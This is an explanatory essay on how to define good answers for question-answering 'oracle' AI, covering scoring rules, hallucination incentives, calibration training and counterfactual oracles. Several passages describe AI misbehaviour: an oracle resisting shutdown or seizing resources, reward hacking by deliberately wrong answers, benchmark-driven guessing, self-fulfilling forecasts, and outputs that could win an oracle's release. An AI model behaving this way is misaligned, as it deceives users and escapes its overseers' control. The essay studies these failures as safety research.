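# Defining good answers for AI systems that only answer questions

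## What an answer-only system is, and why it needs a measure of good answers

In writing on AI safety, an oracle is an AI system that only answers questions. It does not send emails, place orders or run machinery. A person (the questioner) asks a question, reads the answer and decides what to do about it. Oracles are appealing because they should do less harm than systems that act in the world, and a correct answer to a question like "which drug would cure this cancer?" would still be valuable.

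The oracle has to choose one reply from the enormous number possible for any question, so it needs some measure of how good an answer is. This measure has proved hard to write down. Truth alone is not enough, because many true replies are useless, and most of the obvious fixes reward some other kind of bad answer.

*Oracle AI*, an entry in the LessWrong wiki by pedrochaves, Alex_Altair and Kaj_Sotala, credits Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, with first suggesting the name "oracle" for such a system. In computability theory, the word has an older meaning, a hypothetical device that solves some class of problem in a single step. In a mailing list message, *Re: Passive AI* (2005), Bostrom thought that a goal of answering questions within simple limits would be easier to specify than a goal of remaking the world as humanity would want it on reflection. His sketch of such a goal was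 to find the most accurate answer possible within five seconds, using only certain circuits and sources of information, and print it on ten pages. This already contains a measure of good answers, since it requires accuracy and limits length, but it leaves open what the ten pages should be about. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom developed the idea at length in *Thinking inside the box* (2012) and cautiously concluded that an oracle would probably be safer than an unrestricted AI.

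Present AI systems mostly answer questions, but they now also use tools and carry out work for users. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), which uses OpenAI's own data, reports that 21.9% of ChatGPT turns in the week before 11 June 2026 called at least one external tool. Fewer than 1% of active users on personal plans had used Codex, OpenAI's system for carrying out work for users, in the preceding 28 days, compared with 17.3% of users on organisational plans.

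### Oracles, agents and tools

An agent chooses actions for the results it expects and carries them out itself. The distinction between an agent and an oracle seems fairly clear, but a third term, "tool", has caused much confusion. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, introduced it to the debate. In a critique reposted as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, Karnofsky (2012) objected that the Singularity Institute, a research group working on the risks of advanced AI, had simply assumed that any such AI would be an agent.

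Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which scores several routes on factors such as distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. A user who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it. Karnofsky generalised this into two short sets of instructions, one for an agent and one for a tool. Both begin by calculating, from a fixed set of data D, which action A would maximise some parameter P. The agent then executes A, while the tool summarises the calculation for the user, including what A is, what intermediate outcomes it would probably produce, and which other actions also scored high on P. The tool's instructions don't direct it to maximise anything through its display, so he argued that there is no reason to expect the display to deceive. The tool may still misread a question and rank the wrong option first.

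Karnofsky thought of oracles as something different. In the discussions he had read, an oracle was either a hostile agent locked in a box or an agent carefully built to want to answer helpfully. Bostrom later used the word more broadly. Grace (2014) summarises his usage in *Superintelligence 15*, a reading guide to his book *Superintelligence*. An oracle could be a tool with nothing agent-like about it, or a rational agent that can act only through its answers. The broader usage seems better, because "oracle" describes what a system outputs and "tool" describes how it works inside, so the same system can be both. Whether or not an oracle is also a tool, somebody has to decide what it should output.

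### Utility, reward and expected value

A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes. For an oracle, the function rates answers. This answer utility can be written U(q, a, w), where q is the question, a is the answer, and w is the state of the world, meaning all the facts that bear on the question. It depends on w because "the bridge is open" is a good answer when the bridge is open and a dangerous one when it is closed. It depends on q because the same sentence, even if true, doesn't answer a question about train times.

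The oracle will not usually know w. It has probabilities, and so it needs the idea of expected value, which is an average weighted by probability. A ticket that pays £10 with probability one fifth, and otherwise nothing, has an expected value of £2. The expected utility of an answer works the same way:

EU(a) = Σ P(w) × U(q, a, w), summed over every possible world state w.

Suppose an oracle is asked whether it will rain tomorrow. It puts the chance of rain at 0.7, and U is 1 for a correct reply and 0 for a wrong one. "Yes" has an expected utility of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7 and "no" has 0.3, so an oracle that picks the answer with the highest expected utility replies "yes". But a complete U has to give a number to every possible reply, including "perhaps", "take a coat", a history of meteorology and a page of random letters, and scoring only correct and wrong replies does not obviously cover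 any of these. Most of the difficulty is in defining U, because calculating expected utility is routine once U exists.

Reward differs from utility, though people often confuse the two. Reward is the score the system receives, in training or in use, while answer utility is what its designers want that score to track. If the designers mark answers against a printed key that contains a misprint, the system earns full reward for reproducing the misprint, but that answer has low utility for anyone who relies on it.

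### The argument that answering needs a goal

An oracle needs a measure of good answers because it has a goal, whether or not its builders think of it that way. The standard argument that it has a goal is still Yudkowsky's in *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008). He was replying to the claim that an oracle would just answer questions without trying to achieve anything, which he reported as the most common opening remark from people who reinvent the idea.

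The argument starts from how rare useful answers are. With 3,000 characters to a page and 30 characters to choose from, the ten printed pages in Bostrom's sketch could be filled in 30 to the power of 30,000 different ways, a number more than 44,000 digits long. Hardly any of these printouts are readable, far fewer relate to the question, and fewer still are right.

A system that repeatedly gives useful answers to questions its builders did not foresee cannot be landing in that tiny region by luck. Something in how it works must favour useful strings over the rest. Yudkowsky extended the point to everything that happens before the system answers. The system has to decide which knowledge to acquire and what to keep from a large amount of data. He had in mind a machine that rewrites its own program, so it also has to decide which changes to its code would be improvements. In each case, only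 a small fraction of the many possible choices are good ones.

The last step is to call the target a goal. Yudkowsky allowed that one could quibble about that word, but he insisted that there was "optimization pressure", which he measured by how small a target the process can hit in how large a space. He also explained why people miss it. Someone who hears "what time is it?" and replies "7:30" does not feel that they are pursuing anything. Yet they wanted to answer, and did so by looking at a watch they had bought for the purpose, using a brain that evolution had shaped over a very long time. People overlook all of this, so answering seems like something that can happen by itself.

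This strongly supports the conclusion that a system that reliably gives good answers embodies some criterion for selecting them. Yudkowsky also wanted to show that the goal of answering gives rise to further goals, such as acquiring information and improving the system's own code. In the extreme case that pedrochaves and colleagues describe, an oracle converts all the matter around it into computing hardware so that it can answer more accurately, and kills everyone in the process. This stronger conclusion requires that the system can affect the world in ways other than answering (or can use its answers to do so), and that its method of selecting answers takes those ways into account. A commenter under Yudkowsky's essay objected that a kettle boils water because it can do nothing else, and that nobody outside a sealed box can tell whether it contains a special-purpose machine or a general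 problem-solver whose goal keeps it to one job. The objection seems right, but it only counts against the stronger conclusion.

Even the weaker conclusion makes the choice of measure very important. Yudkowsky mentioned a universe filled with tiny users who ask tiny questions and receive quick, low-effort answers, which is roughly what a powerful optimiser would produce if its score were the number of questions answered. Another commenter imagined a score that counts verified correct predictions to date. A system that maximises this count does better if nobody ever switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent shutdown. Both failures come from the form of the measure and don't require any malice in the machine.

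Karnofsky found Yudkowsky's argument vague and objected that it ignored ordinary software, which optimises without pursuing anything. He may well be right about motives, but his tool still needs a criterion, because the parameter P is one. A commenter on *Superintelligence 16*, a discussion of tool AI, said that Google Maps has the prosaic goal of arranging the pixels on the user's screen to show the shortest route. Nobody needs to argue about P in that case because drivers had agreed on what makes a route good long before anyone wrote the program, but there is no such agreement about answers to arbitrary questions. The tool's second step, the user-friendly summary, also needs a standard for good summaries, a gap that Yudkowsky pointed out in his later reply to Karnofsky.

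### A system that only holds probabilities

In the comments on Yudkowsky's essay, a reader who signed himself Shane, whom Karnofsky identifies as the AI researcher Shane Legg, objected to the argument. He proposed a system more passive than an oracle that composes replies. It would take in data, update one huge probability distribution, and halt. People could then inspect the distribution to look up, for instance, the probability of one future event given that another occurs. Legg compared the system to a very fancy version of gzip, the common file-compression program, and saw no place in it for goals or attempts to gather information. He thought the danger lay in what people might do with the output, or in their deciding to let the machine collect its own data.

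A commenter, Vladimir, replied that this was the same AI in the same box. He argued that accurate beliefs are a narrow target like any other, and that more computing power would help to hit it. Legg did not accept that a program that runs and stops has any use for more resources, and he seems to be right, at least for a program as simple as the one he described. Vladimir later guessed, more carefully, that the trouble begins when a system models its own hardware and the outside world as parts of a single computation. Legg found this plausible, and admitted that a harmless compressor might differ very little from such a system.

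Yudkowsky objected that a very capable predictor could be dangerous. The world contains programs, he argued, so such a predictor must be able to infer arbitrary programs and run them. If it were asked what a typical hostile AI would do, its predictive distribution might have to contain a working copy of one. If it searched for the best prediction algorithm, the winner might predict well because it contained a self-improving AI or because it took over unguarded computers elsewhere. Another commenter doubted this, arguing that a search for compression methods with provable efficiency would never find such an algorithm. Legg conceded that running arbitrary code could be a problem, but said he had in mind something closer to context tree weighting, a fixed statistical method that predicts the next symbol from the ones just before it. Yudkowsky asked whether it could infer Newton's laws, and said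 that if it couldn't, it fell well short of what he meant by an oracle. Legg guessed that the plain method could not, though a variant might approximate the effect of the laws in its forecasts, and he added that such a machine could still make a great deal of money in financial markets.

So the passive design gains safety but limits what the system can work out, and the two men disagreed mainly about whether such a limited system should be called an oracle. Either way, the system needs a measure of good answers in two places. First, infinitely many distributions are compatible with any finite body of data, and the updating algorithm in effect scores them by favouring some over others. Second, somebody has to read the result. A joint distribution over just 300 yes-or-no facts has 2 to the power of 300 entries, about 2 × 10^90, which is too many for anyone to inspect. Either the questioner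 writes an exact query, and so does part of the oracle's work, or software chooses which few numbers to show and needs a standard for choosing well.

### Four roads into town

A small example makes the possible standards easier to compare. Four roads lead into a town, and each is open with probability one half, independently of the others. The questioner must pick one road and asks the oracle, "Which roads are open?"

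Here q is that question, and w records whether each of the four roads is open or closed. The answer a can be any string of text. It might be a complete list of the open roads, which is what the question literally asks for. It might be "take the east road", which does not answer the question as worded but may be all the questioner needs. It might be "the open ones", which is true whatever the state of the roads. The oracle could also give forty pages on the condition of the tarmac that include the list somewhere, or a confident but false report that pleases the questioner by naming the road they already hoped to take. Most people can quickly sort these replies into good and bad. The task is to find a function U that sorts them the same way, and does so even for questions whose answers nobody can check directly.

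U could reward any of six things:

- accuracy: whether what the answer states is true, or how well its probabilities fit the facts;
- information: how much the answer reduces uncertainty about the world;
- brevity: how few words, or bits, the answer takes;
- usefulness for a decision: how much better the questioner chooses with the answer than without it;
- approval: how highly the questioner rates the answer;
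- understanding: how closely the questioner's own beliefs match the facts after reading it.

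## Scoring answers by accuracy

Suppose an oracle is asked whether it will rain, and gets 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. It will answer "yes" whether it puts the chance of rain at 0.7 or 0.99, but the difference matters to someone planning an outdoor wedding. The natural improvement is to let the oracle answer with a probability and score it once the day is over.

Some scoring rules reward an oracle for reporting more certainty than it has. Suppose the oracle loses points equal to the gap between the probability of rain it reports and the outcome, where rain counts as 1 and a dry day as 0. If its actual estimate is 0.7 and it reports 0.7, its expected loss is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42 points. If it reports 1 instead, its expected loss is only 0.3.

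### Proper scoring rules

A proper scoring rule is a score for forecasts whose expected value is highest when the forecaster reports what it believes. The simplest one squares the gap. Forecasters know it as the quadratic rule, or as the Brier score, after Glenn Brier, who published it in a weather journal in 1950:

S(F, o) = −(F − o)²

Here o is the report and F is the outcome. An oracle that believes 0.7 can expect these scores:

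- reporting 0.7: −(0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7²) = −0.21
- reporting 0.5: −(0.7 × 0.5² + 0.3 × 0.5²) = −0.25
- reporting 1: −(0.7 × 0² + 0.3 × 1²) = −0.30

For any report o, the expected score is −0.21 − (o − 0.7)². The second term is the penalty for misreporting, and it is zero only when o = 0.7. The first term is the penalty for uncertainty about the weather, and only better information can reduce it, so the rule rewards knowledge as well as honesty.

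The logarithmic rule gives a score of ln o if the event happens and ln(1 − o) if it does not. With the same belief of 0.7, the expected scores are −0.61 for reporting 0.7, −0.69 for 0.5 and −1.39 for 0.99. A report of 1 has an expected score of minus infinity, because the score would be minus infinity on a dry day. The truthful report is best under both rules, but they penalize confident mistakes very differently, which causes problems when people train language models with them.

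Both rules come from a single recipe. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, use it to build the reward for an oracle that forecasts some measurable quantity F, such as a share price in three months' time. Take any smooth function g that is strictly convex, which means that its graph curves upwards everywhere like a bowl, and write g′ for its slope. Then the following rule is proper:

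S(F, o) = g(o) + (F − o)g′(o)

To see why, let m be the value the oracle expects F to have. Its expected score for reporting o is then g(o) + (m − o)g′(o), which is the height at m of the tangent to g at o. Because g curves upward, its graph lies above each tangent except at the point where they touch. The expected score is therefore less than g(m) unless o = m, where it equals g(m).

Choosing g(o) = o² gives S = F² − (F − o)². This is the quadratic rule plus F², which the oracle cannot affect if its forecast does not change the outcome. Choosing g(o) = o ln o + (1 − o) ln(1 − o) gives the logarithmic rule.

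An oracle can also answer several questions at once and receive the sum of the scores. For the four roads into town, it could report one probability per road. Under the quadratic rule, an oracle with no information about the roads reports 0.5 for each and scores −1 in total, whichever roads are open, while an oracle with complete information scores 0.

### Scoring "I don't know"

Many questions ask for a name or a date, and the questioner may prefer a plain answer to a list of probabilities. The oracle can still express doubt by declining to answer. A common scheme gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer, where t is a number between 0 and 1 that the questioner or examiner picks.

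If an oracle's best answer has probability p of being right, the expected score for giving it is p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t). This simplifies to (p − t)/(1 − t), which is positive exactly when p is greater than t, so the oracle should answer only when its confidence exceeds t. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. At a confidence of 0.8, the expected score for answering is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, so the oracle should answer. At 0.7, it is 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so the oracle should not answer.

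The right t depends on how much harm a mistake would do. A threshold of 0.5 is reasonable for a pub quiz, where a wrong answer does about as much harm as a right one does good. A threshold of 0.9, with a penalty of 9, suits a question about the load limit of a lift. Ordinary right-or-wrong marking sets t = 0, so a guess never scores worse than not answering.

### Why language models guess

Most tests of language models use that special case. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this is a large part of why the models make things up. In their first example, they asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

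Their explanation has two parts. The first concerns pretraining, in which a model learns to imitate a huge body of text. Grammar follows patterns that a model can learn, but birthdays don't, so the model has very little evidence for a birthday that appears only once in the text. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it turns out to be right. In a simplified setting, Kalai and colleagues prove that a well-calibrated model's error rate on facts like birthdays is roughly at least the share of them that appear exactly once. If a fifth of the birthdays in the text appear once, the model should invent answers to at least about a fifth of birthday questions, even if the text contains no errors. A model could avoid these errors by always saying "I don't know", but it would then imitate the text poorly.

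The second part explains why later training doesn't remove the problem. Developers choose between models by their scores on well-known tests. Kalai and colleagues examined ten of these and found that nine mark answers simply as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining, while the tenth, WildBench, may give partial credit. Under right-or-wrong marking, abstaining is never a model's best option, whatever probabilities it assigns to the possible answers. A model that always guesses will therefore score higher than one with the same knowledge that admits when it is unsure.

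The 2025 paper proposes stating the abstention rule, including the value of t, in the question itself. It mistakenly gives the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2, but its own formula gives 3. Some human exams tell candidates how they penalise wrong answers, including India's JEE and, in earlier years, the American SAT.

The journal version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), tests this remedy on four models that were at the frontier in late 2025, using SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. For each model, it compares ordinary answering with a simple way of reducing errors, in which the model answers twice and abstains if it finds that the two answers disagree. It scores both methods with and without the rule in the question. In the table, each arrow goes from the mean score for ordinary answering to the mean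 score with the double check.

| Model | No penalty, rule not stated | No penalty, rule stated | Penalty of 1, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

Under plain accuracy, the double check lowers every model's score, so a developer who watches only that number would reject it. Once the question states the scoring rule, the double check helps in every case. The last column is stronger evidence of this than the middle one, because at zero penalty the experimenters changed the procedure and had the model pick the better of its two answers instead of abstaining. Claude Opus 4.5 also gained nine points of accuracy just from being told to guess, so caution explains some of its apparent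 ignorance in the first column.

The same experiment shows that telling a model the rule is not enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the double check, so they would have done better by refusing every question. Their answers were much too unreliable to justify answering so often.

Language models have some internal measure of their own uncertainty. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-4o could abstain but was given no confidence threshold for doing so. The study estimated the model's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to its answers, corrected for overconfidence, and found that it abstained more often as this estimate fell. It abstained half the time when its estimated confidence was 77%. No questioner had set this threshold, though it may suit some of them.

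### Training a model to state its confidence

Reinforcement learning offers a more direct remedy. The model produces answers, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. If the score contains a proper scoring rule, training should push the model towards honest confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to give an answer together with a confidence q, using this reward:

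R = F − (q − F)²

F is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, so the reward is one point for a correct answer plus the quadratic rule's score for the stated confidence.

The first term is necessary because the model now chooses the answer as well as the confidence. Under the quadratic rule alone, a model could reply that Paris is in Brazil, state a confidence of 0, and receive a perfect score. With both terms, a model that honestly reports a probability p of being right has an expected score of p − p(1 − p) = p². This score increases with p, so the model does best by giving the answer to which it assigns the highest probability. The reward is the general recipe with g(o) = o², because F² = F when F is 0 or 1. Armstrong and O'Rourke had already shown that any increasing g leads a system to pick the most probable answer and state its probability correctly.

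The logarithmic rule doesn't work so well here. If a correct answer earns one point plus the logarithmic score, a model that is 50% sure of its best answer expects 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 points from giving that answer and reporting its confidence honestly. A deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 earns 0, which is better until the model is about 65% sure of its best answer. Damani and colleagues explain that this happens because the logarithmic penalty has no limit, so no fixed bonus for correctness can always outweigh it.

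Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, call this "confidence reward hacking" and report that it can occur on practical datasets. They also identify three conditions that make a reward immune. Stating higher confidence must never lower the reward for a right answer or raise it for a wrong one. Reporting honest confidence must maximize the expected reward. And the expected reward for an honest report must not fall as the answer becomes more likely to be right. The combination that Damani and colleagues used meets these conditions, but it fails if the designer gives the quadratic term more weight than the correctness term. If the quadratic term has double weight, a model that is less than 50% sure can expect a higher reward for answering wrongly on purpose.

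Whether a scoring rule is proper depends only on which report scores best, not on how much the rule penalizes reports close to the best one. That penalty matters because trained models usually end up near the best report rather than exactly on it. The quadratic rule penalizes a confidence that is 0.2 too high as much as one that is 0.2 too low. Tan and colleagues constructed rewards that penalize one more than the other, and found that the trained models tended to err in the direction with the smaller penalty. A designer who worries more about overconfidence than underconfidence can therefore choose a rule that penalizes overconfidence more.

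These confidence rewards are closely related to the abstention scheme, because averaging abstention scores over questioners with different thresholds can produce a confidence reward. Each questioner accepts the model's answer if its stated confidence c is at least their threshold t, and otherwise treats it as an abstention. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) scales the scores so that a right answer earns 1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention 2t − 1, which keeps the break-even point at t. If the thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average score is 1 − (1 − c)² for a right answer and −c² for a wrong one, which is exactly the reward of Damani and colleagues. Tan and colleagues prove that every reward in their immune class is a weighted average of this kind, apart from constants added to the score, so a designer who picks one is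 also choosing how much weight each threshold gets.

### How well the training works

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small open model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the relevant paragraphs so that many questions were hard or impossible to answer from the text provided. Their main measure was calibration error. To calculate it, they grouped answers by stated confidence and averaged the gap between each group's confidence and the share of its answers that were right.

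On HotpotQA, ordinary training, which rewarded only correctness, gave 63.0% accuracy and a calibration error of 0.37. The combined reward gave 62.1% accuracy and an error of 0.03. On mathematics problems, it reduced the error from 0.26 to 0.10, again with almost no loss of accuracy. Asking the ordinary model to reason about its doubts before stating a confidence lowered its HotpotQA error only to 0.34, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

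The results are less impressive in two respects. A second model that only judged the first model's answers had a calibration error of 0.07 on HotpotQA and the same 0.10 on mathematics, though this required training and running two models. The HotpotQA-trained model had a calibration error of 0.21 on six other sets of questions that were not in its training data. This is much better than the 0.46 from ordinary training but still large, and the model sometimes gave high confidence to answers that contradicted one another.

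In a later project, *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, He, He and colleagues (2026) trained a model to obey whatever threshold appears in the question. An earlier attempt, Explicit Risk Thresholding, had varied the threshold during training, but its model behaved almost the same at every setting. The 2026 paper identifies a simple cause. The usual training method takes a group of attempts at the same question, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and divides by the spread of the rewards. Suppose half of the attempts are right and half are wrong. With a penalty of 1 for wrong answers, the rewards are 1 and −1, which become +1 and −1. With a penalty of 9, the rewards are 1 and −9, with an average of −4 and a spread of 5, so they also become +1 and −1, and the model is trained without the difference in penalty that was supposed to teach it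 about the threshold.

He and colleagues stopped dividing by the spread. Penalties that grow without limit would dominate the learning, so they also gradually shrank the rewards at high thresholds during training, without changing the break-even confidence. Averaged over eight sets of test questions, their smaller model abstained on about 19% of questions when the target was 0.1 and about 49% when it was 0.9. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%.

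The model clearly responds to the target, but at a target of 0.9 it still fell about nine percentage points short. It met every target on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. On SimpleQA-Verified, a set of obscure factual questions of which it could answer only about 5%, it missed by an average of 38 points across the targets. A model with ordinary training missed by 39. A larger model did hardly better on these questions. He and colleagues suggest that errors on such questions come from missing facts, so confidence control can do less to help. This seems right, but it is discouraging, because questioners most need to know whether to believe an answer when it concerns obscure facts.

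### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) proposes Scientist AI, a much more capable system that would output only probabilities. It combines a world model, which generates causal theories to explain the evidence, with an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer queries. Both theories and queries consist of logical statements, in ordinary or formal language, and the reply to a query is the probability that a statement is true.

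Bengio and colleagues want the system to give the probability of an event, whereas an ordinary language model gives the probability of a piece of text. "The east road is open" and "the east road is not closed" describe the same fact, but the second is a much rarer sentence, so a language model gives it a lower probability. Bengio and colleagues also want the system to handle hypothetical questions and things that nobody observes directly.

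The design resembles Shane Legg's passive predictor, but adds a way to ask it questions. It also gives the system very little scope to influence people, because it is harder to persuade someone with a number between 0 and 1 than with ten pages of prose.

Much depends on the world model. *AI and World Models* (2026) points out that any proof of a safety property also relies on a model of the world, and that the short-term plans for Scientist AI use neural networks for both the world model and inference. It also describes a companion design, an "Engineer AI" that would follow established engineering practice, and argues that the two designs share their main difficulties. It is more hopeful about inference, because ordinary software can check a chain of reasoning that a neural network has proposed. But this check cannot show that the starting theory is true. The results on obscure facts suggest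 that neural networks can be confidently wrong when they lack knowledge, even after training designed to prevent it.

Scoring is also difficult when nobody can observe whether a statement is true. A scoring rule can correct the system's forecast of tomorrow's rain, but there is no observed outcome to compare with its probability that "the minister meant to mislead parliament". The system must base that probability on theories that fit what people can observe, and two theories may fit equally well but disagree about the minister. The resulting probability may still be useful.

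Another worry, which Legg shared, is how people would use the output. A user could ask for the probability of reaching some goal under each of a thousand possible actions, carry out the action with the highest probability, and repeat. The user and oracle together would then behave much like an agent. The objection is fair, but it applies to any oracle good enough to be useful, and a person or a separate program still has to supply the goal.

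### Which statement to score

All of these schemes need a checkable outcome. Armstrong and O'Rourke restrict their forecasting oracle to quantities that people can specify fully in advance. Its answers about whether a medical treatment will work are useful only if someone tries the treatment whenever the oracle's reward depends on the result. Where no such test exists, developers usually rely on human graders, who may reward answers that merely look right.

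Longer answers are even harder to score. Kalai and colleagues note that their scheme could cover a request for a biography by marking the whole answer wrong if it contained any falsehood, but a biography with one wrong date is clearly better than one with twenty. They also describe a user who asks about phones, meaning landlines, and receives an accurate answer about mobile phones. A marker who saw only the question and the answer would find nothing wrong.

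Even when the outcome is easy to check, a scoring rule doesn't say which true statement the oracle should make. Suppose the oracle is 90% sure about each of the four roads, and may make any one claim it likes and state its confidence. Under the reward of Damani and colleagues, an honest claim with probability p of being true earns p² on average:

- a full account of all four roads has a probability of 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, and earns 0.43;
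- a claim about a single road has a probability of 0.9 and earns 0.81;
- "the east road is either open or closed" is certain and earns 1.

The highest-scoring answer is useless, and "the open ones" would score just as high. Abstention scoring has the same weakness, because an answer that is certain to be true gets the full point at any confidence threshold.

This failure occurs because the expected reward has to rise with the probability of being right, or the model would gain by being wrong on purpose. If a question has a fixed set of competing answers, such as the possible dates of one person's birthday, the model earns the most by giving the most likely date, which is what the questioner wants. But if the model can choose among claims of every kind, it earns the most by making the easiest ones, since they are the most likely to be right.

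The questioner can prevent this by fixing the claims, for example by asking for a separate probability for each of the four roads. The oracle then chooses only the numbers, and a proper scoring rule rewards it for reporting the probabilities it actually believes. But this works only because the questioner already knows that there are four roads and that what matters is whether they are open. Someone who asks which drug would cure a cancer may not know the candidates, and the most valuable answer could be a compound nobody had thought to list.

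## Answers that change the facts they are scored on

Proper scoring rules reward honest forecasts only when the forecast has no effect on the outcome. Forecasts of rain meet this condition, but many of the forecasts people would ask an oracle for do not. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a research survey, gives the example of a forecast of the fastest driving route, which becomes wrong when many drivers follow it and cause a jam. Other forecasts cause the outcome they predict. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothetical case in which a respected question-answering system predicts that a company will go bankrupt within a week. Investors lose confidence as a result, and the company goes bankrupt. Machine learning researchers call both kinds of forecast performative.

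### A forecast that causes a bank run

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, describe a newspaper whose AI system forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers look at the forecast before deciding whether to withdraw their money. If the newspaper prints a probability p, the actual probability of a run becomes

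f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

The subtracted term is zero when p is 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9, so only these three forecasts, called fixed points, come true. The table shows an oracle's expected score under the quadratic rule, which subtracts the squared gap between forecast and outcome.

| Printed forecast | Actual chance of a run | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.09 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | −0.24 |
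| 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.09 |
| 1 | 0.946 | −0.054 |

The oracle scores best by announcing that a run is certain. The bank still survives about one time in twenty, so this forecast is slightly wrong, but it scores better than all three honest forecasts. A nearly certain event is easier to forecast than a doubtful one, and here the oracle can make a run nearly certain by forecasting it, so it needs no ill will towards the bank to give this answer.

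Everitt and colleagues analyse the problem with a causal diagram. One arrow runs from the answer to the state of the world, because people read the answer and act on it. Another runs from the state of the world to the reward, because the reward depends on whether the answer turns out correct. They prove that a system can have an incentive to influence something only if a chain of arrows leads from that thing to the reward, after removing any arrows that bring the system useless information. The oracle therefore has a possible motive to change the world and a means of doing so. The diagram doesn't show how strong the motive is, which depends on numbers like those in the bank example.

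Removing either the arrow from the world to the reward or the arrow from the answer to the world would solve the problem. But the first change would leave no reward for accuracy, and the second would mean that nobody reads the answer.

### The counterfactual oracle

The counterfactual oracle removes the two arrows at different times. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's version, it works as follows:

1. The questioner asks for the value of some measurable quantity F, and the oracle reports a number o.
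2. A random device decides whether to hide the report. Hiding it is the erasure event, E, and has a small probability, perhaps one in a hundred.
3. If E happens, nobody ever sees o. An automatic system stores it, waits until the value of F is known, and gives the oracle the score S(F, o), where S is a proper scoring rule.
4. If E does not happen, the oracle gets a reward of 0 and shuts down. Only then do people read o.

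The reward is R = I_E S(F, o), where I_E is 1 if E happens and 0 if it doesn't. The expected reward is therefore

P(E) × (the expected value of S(F, o), given E)

The oracle cannot change P(E), so it does best by maximising the second factor. When E happens, nobody reads o, so o cannot affect F, and the usual argument for proper scoring rules applies again. The best report is E(F | E), the expected value of F given that nobody reads the report. The oracle must choose o before the device decides, so people get this report in the other ninety-nine cases.

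To test the design, Armstrong and O'Rourke make the deliberately pessimistic assumption that at least one possible output would get people to release the oracle, and that the oracle would then receive the highest possible reward. An ordinary oracle would choose that output, but a counterfactual oracle gains nothing from it because it has already shut down with a reward of 0 by the time anyone reads the output.

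The design requires a question whose answer an automatic system can measure, and a questioner who does not put the same question to a second oracle after an erasure. Otherwise, the first oracle could predict this and forecast a world in which people act on the second oracle's answer, which might be self-fulfilling. The questioner wants to know what would happen if both oracles were silent, written E(F | E₁, E₂). The same problem arises if a rival firm runs its own oracle on the same share price and the two firms do not coordinate their erasures.

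This discipline is hardest to keep when the answer matters most. Someone who asks whether a bank is about to fail must accept that, one time in a hundred, they will get no answer and must not look for one elsewhere. Learning is also slow, because the oracle gets feedback only from erasures. A higher P(E) would speed up learning but hide more answers. Armstrong and O'Rourke ease this trade-off by letting one erasure cover many questions.

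A machine still processes the hidden answer, so the safety argument fails if some answer could corrupt the automatic scorer. The argument also assumes that the oracle pursues exactly the reward R. Training on R may produce a system that pursues something else, and erasures would not remove that system's reasons to influence its readers.

### Twenty-six companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network as a counterfactual oracle to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. When nobody read the forecast, the first company made a profit of 25, the second 24, and so on down to 0. When people read it, investors and customers reacted, and a company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast.

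A company would make 6 if nobody read the oracle's forecast. If the oracle reports 6 and people read it, the company makes 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. The forecast that comes true is 10.5, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5.

During training, the average squared error fell to zero for the hidden forecasts but not for the published ones. A fully trained oracle reports the profit a company would make if nobody read the forecast, and publishing the forecast then raises the actual profit to 1.3 times that figure. Published forecasts are therefore always too low, except for the one company whose profit is 0.

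The example also shows why it would be risky to reward published forecasts instead. Under the penalty −(F − o)², the oracle would report 10.5, which is at least accurate. Armstrong and O'Rourke's general recipe adds F² to this score, giving 2Fo − o². Both rules are safe when the forecast is erased, but when it is published, F = 4.2 + 0.6o and the second score becomes 8.4o + 0.2o². This grows without limit as o increases, so the oracle would forecast the largest profit it could write down.

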